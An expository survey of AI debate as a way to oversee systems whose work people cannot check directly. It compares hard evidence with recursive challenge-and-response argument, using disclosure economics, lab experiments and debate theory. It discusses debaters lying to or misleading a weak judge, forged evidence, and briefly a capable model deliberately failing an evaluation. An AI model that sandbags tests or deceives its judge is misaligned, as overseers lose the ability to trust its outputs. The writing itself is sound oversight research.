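# Hard evidence and recursive argument as the basis of claims in AI debate

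## Verifiable facts and the rules of AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them, usually a person, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the related question of when a decision maker can learn the truth from parties who know it and have a stake in the decision, such as litigants, lobbyists and sellers. Their most encouraging answers assume that the parties can hide facts but cannot fake them, which is not obviously true of AI debate.

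Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing before a judge about whether to reopen a bridge. Both have read a 400-page inspection report that the judge has not. Alice, who opposes reopening, relies on page 212, where the inspectors recorded a crack in a main girder. She can show the judge the page or simply state that it records a crack. The judge may read much the same words either way, but, barring forgery, the page exists only because the inspectors found a crack, while Alice could have written her statement whatever the report contained. If she only makes the statement, the judge will open the page only if Bob demands it. Her statement has weight because Bob has also read the page and can make that demand.

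Actual debates often mix hard evidence and recursive argument. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued in free text and backed their claims with quoted evidence.

### Hard evidence and free assertion

The economists' definition starts from a list of possible states of the world. The bridge example needs only two states. The report records a crack in state t but not in state s. In each state a party can send only certain messages, and M(t) is the set of messages available in state t. A message is evidence against state s if it is in M(t) but not in M(s). The page that records the crack is evidence against s, so a judge who sees it can rule out s no matter how little she trusts Alice.

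Messages of this kind are hard evidence. In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) explain that such evidence exists in some states and not in others, and that only its holder decides whether to present it. Their example is an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. If he never found it, he can't show it. If he has it, he can show it or hide it, and no court can search every place where he might have put it.

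In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021) label each piece of evidence with the set of states in which it is available. Showing the evidence proves that the true state is in that set and refutes every state outside it. This labeling alone implies that no evidence can refute the true state, and that a party who can prove a set when one of its members is the true state can also prove it when any other member is.

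Free assertion, which economists call cheap talk, is the case where the set of available messages, M(t), is the same in every state. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, notes that this set may be very large. A debater with a large vocabulary and skill in argument is still making free assertions if she could have said all the same things had the facts been different.

Most disputes contain both. In Bull and Watson (2000), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, a debtor and a creditor disagree about whether the debtor has paid, and each can bring documents to court:

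| Document | Who can show it | Available if the debtor paid | Available if the debtor did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the creditor | Debtor | Yes | No |
| Cancelled cheque | Debtor | Yes | No |
| A friend's testimony of payment | Debtor | Yes | Yes |
| Bank notice of a bounced cheque | Creditor | No | Yes |
| A colleague's testimony of non-payment | Creditor | Yes | Yes |

The two testimonies are available in both states, so they are free assertions. The other three documents are hard evidence. A missing document can also be evidence. If the debtor shows no cheque, the court may infer that there is none, but only if the debtor would have had a reason to show it. The argument known as unraveling relies on this inference, since the audience treats silence as bad news.

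Bull and Watson can treat a cheque as hard evidence only because they assume that forging one convincingly would cost too much to be worthwhile. That assumption fits AI debate less well, because a language model can write a plausible page 212 as easily as any other text. The page is hard evidence only if software copies it directly from the report or the judge can check it against the original.

Partial verifiability lies between full verifiability and free assertion. Under full verifiability, every state has a message that no other state has. Under partial verifiability, as Escudé defines it, there is at least one state s whose messages are all available in another state t, so M(s) is contained in M(t) and a party in t can always pass for one in s. Free assertion is the limiting case, where a party in any state can pass for one in any other.

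A capable AI model can deliberately fail a difficult test, but a weak model cannot choose to pass it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) base their theory of incentives for AI agents on this asymmetry in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They treat a passed evaluation as hard evidence, which an agent can withhold but cannot fake.

Partial verifiability raises the question of who holds the evidence, which the bridge example obscures. Banerjee and colleagues describe a government deciding on a building project that a construction firm supports and an environmental organisation opposes. Both parties know that the threat to the environment is medium. The firm has a document that rules out a low threat, while the organisation has no hard evidence. The firm wants the government to believe that the threat is low, so it has no wish to use the document, and nobody else can refute that claim.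 The organisation wants the government to believe that the threat is high, which neither party can refute. Lipman and Seppi (1992) study partial verifiability in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, with lobbying, trials and political debates among their examples.

### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two agents see a question and each states an answer. Each agent chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins. The judge might be told to reward the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

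"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer thinks it can change the judge's mind. An agent who switches to a new line of argument, say by proposing Hawaii, concedes the point and should lose. Both agents make their statements without supporting evidence. The judge sees no notice from the passport office, so she relies on her own knowledge and on Bob's strong incentive to object if Alice was wrong.

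The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of the same model play both sides and training rewards the winner. Each side therefore faces an opponent about as strong as itself, and the two improve together, as copies of AlphaZero did at Go. After training, the system can give its answer without holding the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether this holds in any given setting, though they also offer theoretical support, including a proof that with ideal play the game can settle every question in PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems.

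The debate proposal allows for hard evidence. When a question comes with more material than a judge can take in, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, the agents may reveal small parts of it, and the method requires that the revealed part cannot be a lie. The proposal gives the example of a coin toss, which cannot be usefully debated if nobody ever uncovers the coin. The game in OpenAI's web announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), separates claims from evidence. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. They may say anything they like about it, true or false, but each may also reveal a single pixel, which the website ensures is genuine.

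Irving and colleagues argue that limiting each debater to revealing one pixel is hardly a constraint, because Alice can also state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If Bob knows that she is lying, he can use his one pixel to reveal the true colour and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. Her statement therefore carries the same weight as a revealed pixel, because her opponent could have checked it. The argument assumes that Bob knows the true colour and that the judge understands Bob's failure to reveal the pixel as a concession.

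### Subclaims, challenges and leaf steps

In a recursive argument, a debater defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. Her opponent challenges one of them, and she splits that one in turn. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim small enough for the judge to check directly, which is called the leaf step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn, she must divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob says which count is wrong.

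| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | Part Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The leaf step is the claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by three, and Alice loses. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the count above it, and then test one number. Because the counts must add up, a false total forces a false count in at least one half, and Alice can only choose where to put the error. If she had given the correct total of six and counted each half honestly, every challenge would have ended at a number she was right about.

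Alice also said that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and one from 13 to 16. Both claims are true, but the judge checked neither. If the judge accepts them, it is because Bob did not challenge them.

In ordinary work the steps are less uniform. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function through step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version actually in use differs from the one in the documentation. A human can look up which version is in use without understanding the rest of the program, so that is the leaf step.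 (Some papers draw a different tree. In Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the branches are possible messages, and a leaf is a completed debate together with its verdict.)

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a formal theory of debate in which a defender and a challenger take turns narrowing down a calculation until they reach one piece of the original input, which the judge compares with the real thing. They measure oversight by how many bits the judge must look at. They note that the debaters' messages can be arbitrary strings, and that only the judge's checking rule makes debaters follow the intended format. In economists' terms, the messages are free assertions and the input is hard evidence.

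### Correct verdicts and the judgement oracle

Theorists need a model of the judge to prove anything about debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a short question and returns yes or no. When the judge consults this judgement oracle, a person has to answer, so a good protocol needs few of these queries. The debaters can consult it without asking a person, by predicting from their training what a person would say. In a more realistic version, the answers are partly random, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next.

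The oracle represents human judgement and anything else from outside the debate, such as a search result or a camera reading. In the mathematics, asking what page 212 records is the same kind of query as asking whether a contract clause is fair.

A successful debate protocol meets two standards, completeness and soundness, which together mean roughly that an honest debater can defend any true claim and defeat any false one. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Completeness means that when the correct answer is yes, Alice has an honest strategy that wins with at least some fixed probability above one half, such as two thirds, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the correct answer is no, Bob has an honest strategy that keeps Alice's chance of winning below one half by a fixed margin, whatever she does. If the oracle's answers involve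 no chance, the honest side must win every time. The correct answer here is the one that someone would reach by working through the whole problem carefully and consulting the oracle wherever needed, so a debate can meet both standards and still inherit the oracle's mistakes.

### Does a challengeable claim count as evidence?

A debater can type any string in any state, so, taken literally, M(t) never changes and everything said in a debate is free assertion. But if, for every false statement, some sequence of challenges leads to a leaf step at which its author loses, then a debater who wants to win is left with the true statements, and which statements are true depends on the state. The question is whether a claim that the judge checks only if a chain of challenges reaches it behaves like a member of M(t).

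One view, which draws on the economics of disclosure, is that competition between debaters deserves trust only where they can show the judge facts that nobody could have faked. Theorists who design recursive protocols disagree, arguing that the threat of a challenge discourages false claims even when nobody checks them. A third view is that debaters can assert things whether or not they are true, subject to a limited check, so their claims deserve only as much weight as that check can support.

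The disagreement is partly about length, since a debate short enough for a person to judge follows one line of argument and leaves the others unexplored. It is also partly about search. Bob beat Alice's false count because he knew which half was wrong at every split, but a real opponent may not know. The rest is about the leaf step, which may be a fact, such as whether 9 is prime, or only the judge's opinion.

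## The case for hard evidence

The economists' case begins with a seller who has no rival. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that such a seller ends up revealing even unflattering facts if he can hide them but not fake them. The result is stronger when the seller faces a rival with opposing interests, and it then requires much less of the person who decides.

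### Unraveling

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The seller has a certificate that states the quality. He can show it or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. The buyer knows he has it, and she pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

If sellers of every quality kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average quality and pay 5.5. A seller with quality 10 would do better to show his certificate and collect 10. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has quality 9 at most, so she would pay him only 5, the average of 1 to 9. A seller with quality 9 now does better to show his certificate too, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 4.5. The same reasoning applies at each lower quality down to 2, where a seller can get 2 by disclosing or 1.5 by staying silent alongside quality 1. He discloses, so the buyer can infer that any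 silent seller has quality 1. A buyer who follows this reasoning will offer 1 to even the first silent seller she meets.

Milgrom has a proof that doesn't go step by step. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. So no seller gets less than his quality, because he could always get that much by showing the certificate. The buyer pays what she expects to receive, so the average price across all ten qualities equals the average quality, 5.5. No seller can get more than his quality either, because that would push the average price above 5.5. Milgrom's own version has a salesman who may report or conceal each of many pieces of data, and a buyer who chooses how much to buy.

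Vague statements don't help the seller. In Grossman's example, a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller must tell the truth but may be imprecise. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer concludes there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes the box is empty.

If anyone can print a certificate, every seller prints a 10, the buyer learns nothing from it, and the price returns to 5.5. She can't fix this by reading the certificates more cleverly. If two certificates in use fetched different prices, every seller would print the one that fetched more, so all certificates in use must fetch the same average price. Adding a rival who can also print anything doesn't help by itself, because his certificates are just as uninformative.

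Grossman's argument does not require lying to be physically impossible. His diamond seller states the stone's weight and guarantees in writing that the buyer can return it if an objective party finds it lighter. Buyers treat a seller who refuses to give the guarantee as if he had said nothing. An unchecked claim can therefore work as hard evidence if it is easy to check later and the result is beyond dispute. A claim about weight meets this standard, but a promise that the product will "make the buyer happy" does not, and neither does a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor may have made a real contribution to the study of ulcers, but Grossman points out that explaining it in detail might take four years' worth of medical training. An AI system with a correct but enormous proof has much the same problem.

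### Yes-or-no decisions

Prices can rise by small amounts, so each seller has an incentive to distinguish himself from slightly worse sellers. A debate judge usually chooses between only two verdicts, which can remove that incentive.

Suppose the price is fixed and the buyer can only accept or reject. She accepts if she expects a quality of 7 or more. The seller says "at least 4" whenever that is true. It is true for qualities 4 to 10, which average 7, so she accepts. A seller with quality 10 could prove it, but he would gain nothing because he makes the sale anyway. Sellers with qualities 1 to 3 cannot truthfully say "at least 4", and she rejects them. Nobody has a reason to change, and the buyer wrongly accepts qualities 4, 5 and 6.

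These mistakes can eliminate everything the buyer might have gained from the seller's information. If accepting is worth the quality minus 7 to her, she would gain 0.6 on average by always knowing the quality, but hearing "at least 4" gains her zero, the same as never buying.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for any finite number of options. In its example, quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer wants a product with its add-on only if she expects quality of at least 0.75. A seller who profits only from the add-on version can disclose only that quality is at least 0.5. The average is then 0.75, so she buys that version, and he sells it twice as often as he would if she knew the quality. If he also earns half as much from selling the plain product, his best plan is to give the same disclosure for a thin band of poor products,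 from 0.25 to about 0.31, as for the best ones, above about 0.69. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in such games, but it is one of many.

In the earlier example, the buyer who needs a quality of at least 7 stops making errors if a competitor who profits when she rejects the product also has a copy of the certificate. When the quality is 4, 5 or 6, the competitor shows her the certificate and she rejects the product. When it is 7 or more, showing his copy would only help the seller, who can show his own. The buyer now accepts every product of quality 7 or more and no others, and her average gain rises from zero to 0.6.

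### Why every equilibrium is correct

The argument extends beyond certificates. Let t be the true state and d(t) the correct decision, meaning the one the decision maker would take if she knew t. Assume that in every state, some party strictly prefers d(t) to any other decision and can prove t, because he has a message that is available only in t.

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing what they send. If the decision maker sometimes chose wrongly in state t, the party who prefers d(t) could gain by sending his proof instead. She would then know that the state was t and choose d(t), whatever anyone else had said. So in every equilibrium she decides correctly in every state.

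A debate between two opposing answers already meets half of the assumption, because whichever answer is correct, the debater who defends it wants the judge to choose it. The rules also let both debaters choose the same answer, but if it is false, either could win by switching to the true one and proving it. The honest debater only needs to rule out every state in which the other answer would be right, just as the competitor could have shown "6 or less" without giving the exact number. The other half of the assumption is refutability, which means that for every false claim some party can produce evidence that rules it out. In a debate, that party must also be the one who gains by using the evidence.

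If evidence can be forged, the proof fails at the step where the decision maker comes to know that the state is t. A party in some other state could have sent the same message, so she can't rule that state out, and the honest party may have no way to change her mind. This is the best reason for giving hard evidence a special status in AI debate. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, though, so some other way of making false claims unprofitable might achieve the same result.

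An example in Gieczewski and Titova's *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) shows that whether a voter learns the truth can depend on who else knows it. An incumbent politician knows whether the country's situation calls for the left-wing or the right-wing challenger, and each is equally likely. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger who suits the situation, 0 from electing the other, and a certain 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. The incumbent can prove the truth but loses office if he does. In one equilibrium the voter learns the truth, but this requires her to treat silence as strong evidence for one particular situation, even though the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet in both. Gieczewski and Titova reject that inference as implausible, and in the equilibrium that survives their test the incumbent stays silent and wins. If the challengers also knew the truth and could prove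 it, the one it favoured would do so.

### What competition replaces

For unraveling to work, the buyer has to know how low the quality could be, what the seller knows, and what he wants. She also has to draw the right conclusion from his silence. A buyer who assumes that silence means average quality will pay 5.5 for a product worth 3.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when competition between interested parties can make up for a decision maker's shortcomings. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If she is not, competition is not generally enough. But with an opposed rival who has proof, she needs neither the sophistication nor the information. She only has to recognise a proof and act on it.

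Suppose two dealers earn commission on the same product of quality 3, and the buyer assumes the quality is average if neither dealer mentions it. Both dealers know the quality, but neither has a reason to disclose it. A third dealer on the same commission wouldn't have a reason to either.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, as an arbitrator might. In the second case, if the correct decision gives the parties the largest possible total welfare, any decision with a smaller total leaves at least one of them worse off, and that party has a reason to produce the evidence. They find that good decisions in other situations require both competition and a sceptical decision maker.

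Milgrom and Roberts's result is among the most encouraging in economics for AI debate. The judge is, by design, less informed than the debaters and shouldn't be relied on to work out what a more capable system's silence means. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' interests are completely opposed. But Milgrom and Roberts assume that the information is verifiable, and making the debaters' interests more opposed doesn't make it verifiable.

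### Where the assumptions fail

The basic unraveling argument depends on five assumptions: nobody can fake evidence, the seller can prove the true state, the buyer knows the seller has the proof, showing the proof costs nothing, and the buyer's decision responds to small changes in her beliefs. The buyer who can only say yes or no violates the last assumption. A rival with interests opposed to the seller's makes that assumption unnecessary, but the other four still matter.

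**Faking.** When forgery was free, the price returned to 5.5, but in practice lying often carries a penalty, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models two sources with opposite biases who report a fact to a receiver choosing between two actions. The sources can misreport the fact, but the penalty grows with the size of the lie. In the competitive equilibrium studied, both sources tell the truth when the fact is far from the point at which the right action changes. Nearer to that point they sometimes distort it, so the receiver's mistakes occur in close cases. Adding the second source helps the receiver if that source's penalty for lying is high enough. However, a sufficiently sceptical receiver can get almost full information from one source and do better than she would with two.

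**A provable truth.** Suppose the seller with quality 8 has no certificate but all the others do. He must stay silent, so the sellers with qualities 1, 2 and 3 stay silent too, because the buyer can't tell them apart from him. The buyer pays the average of the four, 3.5, and a seller with quality 4 still prefers to disclose. The seller with quality 8 loses more than half of what his product is worth, though nobody has lied. A rival who wants a low price won't help him, even if the rival holds the missing certificate. Similarly, in the environmental dispute that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the only party with a useful document wants to keep it hidden.

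**Known possession.** *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firms' share prices. In its model, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019), the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Suppose that only half of sellers have had their product graded, regardless of quality, and that an ungraded seller cannot prove it. The buyer then can't tell whether a seller who shows no certificate is ungraded or hiding a low grade. The buyer pays about 4.64 for a product without a certificate, so graded sellers with qualities 1 to 4 hide their certificates and those with 5 or more show them. A rival can expose the hidden grades only if he has copies of the certificates.

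Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can show investors the fund's recent returns and leave out earlier ones. Investors do not know when trading began, so however long a record he shows them, he cannot prove that he has left out no worse period before it. Milgrom's model excludes this problem by assumption, because his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

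A seller may not disclose everything if disclosure costs money or the buyer has limited time. If showing a certificate costs the seller 2, those with qualities 1 to 4 can all stay silent at a price of 2.5, because even the seller with quality 4 would keep only 2 after paying to disclose. Limited time matters more for debate. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. She still doesn't learn what the rest contain, and neither does the listener in a short debate where the debaters may only reveal facts.

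### Laboratory tests

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling in a game simple enough to play many times. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

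Senders revealed almost all of the highest numbers but often withheld those in the middle. They were right to withhold them, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and the senders' stated beliefs about those guesses were accurate on average. Senders and receivers came from the same pool of subjects, so people seem to find it harder to interpret silence than to take advantage of it. Having played as a sender did not easily correct the receivers' mistake.

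When receivers got direct feedback immediately after each round, they made fewer mistakes over time, and senders eventually moved towards revealing everything but the worst numbers. Feedback about the group as a whole worked much more slowly. When players had no immediate feedback and kept the same role throughout, Jin and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. A judge of difficult AI debates might be in that position, since she may never find out what a debater left out.

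Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added competing senders to a version of the same game. The experiment, run at the University of Nottingham, had 173 subjects, who played 30 rounds without feedback. In the baseline, one sender faced one receiver. In the competition treatment, two senders each had their own secret number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. Only one sender earned money from the round, and the preferred sender had a 75 per cent chance of being that one.

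| Secret number | Revealed without competition | Revealed with competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

Competition affected the numbers 2 and 3 most, but it did not produce full unraveling. Senders still hid about 35 per cent of all numbers, compared with 42 per cent in the baseline. The theory allows roughly 20 per cent at most. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62.

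Receivers earned more with competing senders because they faced silence less often. They had not become more sceptical, as their guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly from those in the baseline. That fits Milgrom and Roberts's idea that competition can substitute for sophistication, but the kind of competition was different. Sheth's senders competed to be chosen, and neither knew the other's number, so neither could expose what the other was hiding. The experiment therefore did not test the hope in AI debate that an opponent who has seen the same evidence will produce it.

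## The case for recursive argument

Unlike Sheth's senders, debaters who have read the same material can expose each other's lies, and debate theorists base their case on this. If Bob can trace any lie Alice tells to a step that the judge can check, Alice does better to tell the truth, and the judge can believe her without seeing any of the documents.

### Why a false count loses

In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, Alice claimed that there are seven primes up to 16. Her claim came down to whether 9 is prime, and she lost. She could have told other lies, but none would have served her better. The reason is easiest to see by starting from the end of the game.

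When the disputed range has shrunk to one number, the judge tests it, so Alice wins exactly when her count is right. The same is true of a range of two if Bob can tell which numbers are prime. For example, the range 9 to 10 contains no primes. If Alice has said zero, she assigns zero to each number and wins whichever one Bob challenges. If she has said one, she must assign it to 9 or 10, and she loses when Bob challenges that number. On a range of four, she must divide her count between two ranges of two, and if the count is wrong, at least one part is wrong too. Two more steps extend the result to a range of 16. Game theorists call this method backward induction.

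Only one of the totals Alice could claim at her first move can survive good play by Bob. There are four primes from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16. If she claims seven, at least one half will be wrong however she splits it, whether into four and three, five and two, or three and four. If she claims six, she can split it correctly into four and two, and Bob has no winning challenge. "Six" is a free assertion, because Alice could have typed "seven" instead. The judge can still learn from it, because Alice knows that Bob could have refuted "seven".

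The game works because correct answers to the parts never add up to a wrong total. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states this property in general form. The debaters and the judge agree in advance on a simple rule for combining answers, which must give the correct answer to a question whenever the answers to its subquestions are correct. For primes, the rule is addition. Another such rule is that a claim is true if all its supporting subclaims are. Under any such rule, if Alice's answers combine into a false conclusion, at least one of them must be false.

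Outside arithmetic, the way a claim is split into subclaims can be wrong. Suppose Alice says that a bridge is safe if its girders and bearings are sound, and leaves out the foundations. Both subclaims may be true and the bridge still unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore require that a person can easily verify that a split is valid, and they accept that this rule may reject valid splits that are too hard to verify.

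Recursive argument can also avoid the problem of Grossman's ulcer doctor, who would need years to explain his contribution to a patient. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about only a single inference. That inference may still contain terms the judge doesn't know, but she can assess it without being taught the whole field.

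### The PSPACE theorem

The judge saves more work as the question grows. Counting the primes up to 2^300, a 91-digit number, would take something like 10^45 steps with the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite. A debate about that count takes 300 challenges, and the judge checks 300 additions and tests whether one number is prime, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to describe this advantage. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve in polynomial time. If one AI system gives it a solution to check, such as the factors of a large number, it can settle the problems in the class NP. If a second system may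 reply, the judge can also settle whether the first player in a game has a move to which the second player has no good answer. A third turn lets it settle whether the first player has a move such that, whatever the second player replies, the first has another good move. Each further turn extends this sequence by one move.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. More precisely, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the correct answer. The proof is short because a textbook result expresses every such problem as a sequence of alternating moves of this kind, in which Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes and Bob has one if it is no.

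PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and predicting the outcome of a physical process after an exponential number of steps if its state at any moment has a reasonably short description. To debate such a prediction, one debater, Alice, states how the process stands at the halfway point and at the end. The other, Bob, says which half contains an error, and they keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this method fails if the process involves chance.

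The theorem limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. In the debate about primes up to 2^300, Alice must know exact counts for ranges that no computer could search, and Bob must know which of her two figures is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and designed prover-estimator debate for debaters with limited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, but it does not establish what two real debaters can do.

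Bob needs less power if Alice writes out all her working. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this arrangement cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which counts the bits that a judge must read. Suppose a calculation consists of about a million (2^20) elementary operations, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts her working or points to an operation whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation, two for its inputs and one for Alice's result, 23 in total.

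If Alice's final answer is wrong, such an operation must exist, because a million correct operations on the real input would have produced the right answer. Bob can find it by checking the operations one at a time. But Alice must write out a million results, whereas in the prime game she gives two figures per turn and never mentions most of what she knows.

### The one-pixel argument

The prime game has no hidden facts, since the judge could count the primes herself if she had time. In the game with a photograph of a cat or a dog, only the debaters can see the photograph, and each may show the judge only one pixel. But Irving and colleagues argue that if Alice says a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, he concedes that it is green.

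One pixel is enough because Bob has to catch Alice only once. She may describe 500 pixels, and Bob can show the judge any one that she describes falsely. But he can show only one, so if he uses it to check a description that turns out to be true, he has no evidence left to contradict what she says next.

In a sample exchange from Irving and colleagues, Alice argues honestly that a picture shows a cat, and says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to reject this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent another explanation, and the argument narrows until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie against players who understood the game.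 They left a formal experiment for later.

Like the buyer in unraveling, the judge treats silence as evidence against the party who stays silent. But the buyer interprets a seller's silence about his own product, while the judge interprets Bob's silence about a claim Alice made. The judge needs to know less about motives than the buyer does.

In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) describe how a sceptical listener must respond when a party discloses too little. Of all the types of party who could have sent the message, she attributes it to a worst-case type, one that none of the others would want to be mistaken for. When sellers always want to seem better than they are, the worst-case type is the seller with the lowest quality consistent with the message. With other motives there may be no such type, for example when only two types could have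 sent the message and each would like to pass for the other. The listener therefore has to know what each type wants. To interpret Bob's silence, a judge needs to know that he wants to win, that he can see the pixel and that he hasn't yet used his reveal. She can then infer that this particular pixel is green.

People may not reliably draw this simpler inference. Receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues trusted a sender's silence too much. Judges might do better with an opponent's silence, because they can see a definite claim and an obvious way for Bob to refute it, but the experiment did not test this. Silence is also weaker evidence when Bob might have missed the lie, just as a missing certificate is weaker evidence when some sellers never had one.

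### Leaving lies out of the model

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses the threat of exposure to simplify a mathematical model. In its feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a function of those values. A debater argues by stating the value of one feature, and the judge can verify one feature per debate.

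A fully general model would allow the debaters to lie about the features' values. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies, reasoning that lying is a bad move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. In their model, stating a feature's value therefore has the same effect as showing the judge the feature itself. Although the debaters start with unsupported assertions, the possibility of a single check makes every statement equivalent to hard evidence, however many they make.

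The shortcut is reasonable under two conditions, which are easy to overlook once the model leaves out lies. First, the penalty for a lie has to outweigh whatever the lie could gain, after allowing for the chance that the opponent misses it. Second, the judge must be able to test the statement. A judge can test "Page 212 records a crack", but not "the inspectors were careless", unless the debaters can break it down into testable claims. Even without lying, debaters can mislead the judge by choosing which true features to mention, and Kovařík and Carey's theorems on feature debate show how badly that can go when the debate is too short.

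### Believe unless refuted

Economists had reached a similar conclusion more than two decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied informed parties who speak in turn to an uninformed decision maker and can prove only some of their claims. They found that surprisingly little proof is needed when the parties have conflicting preferences, even if the decision maker knows very little else about them. An earlier version, circulated in 1992, had already shown that full revelation was possible with very limited provability.

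Lipman (2002) illustrates the idea in *Language and Economics* with an example. Suppose Bob has damaged Alice's property, and a judge must set compensation equal to the damage, a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Alice and Bob both know the figure. Alice wants a high award and Bob a low one. Alice, who speaks first, can prove nothing. Bob cannot prove the true figure either, but he can rule out any single false one. For example, he might have a document showing only that the damage was not 700.

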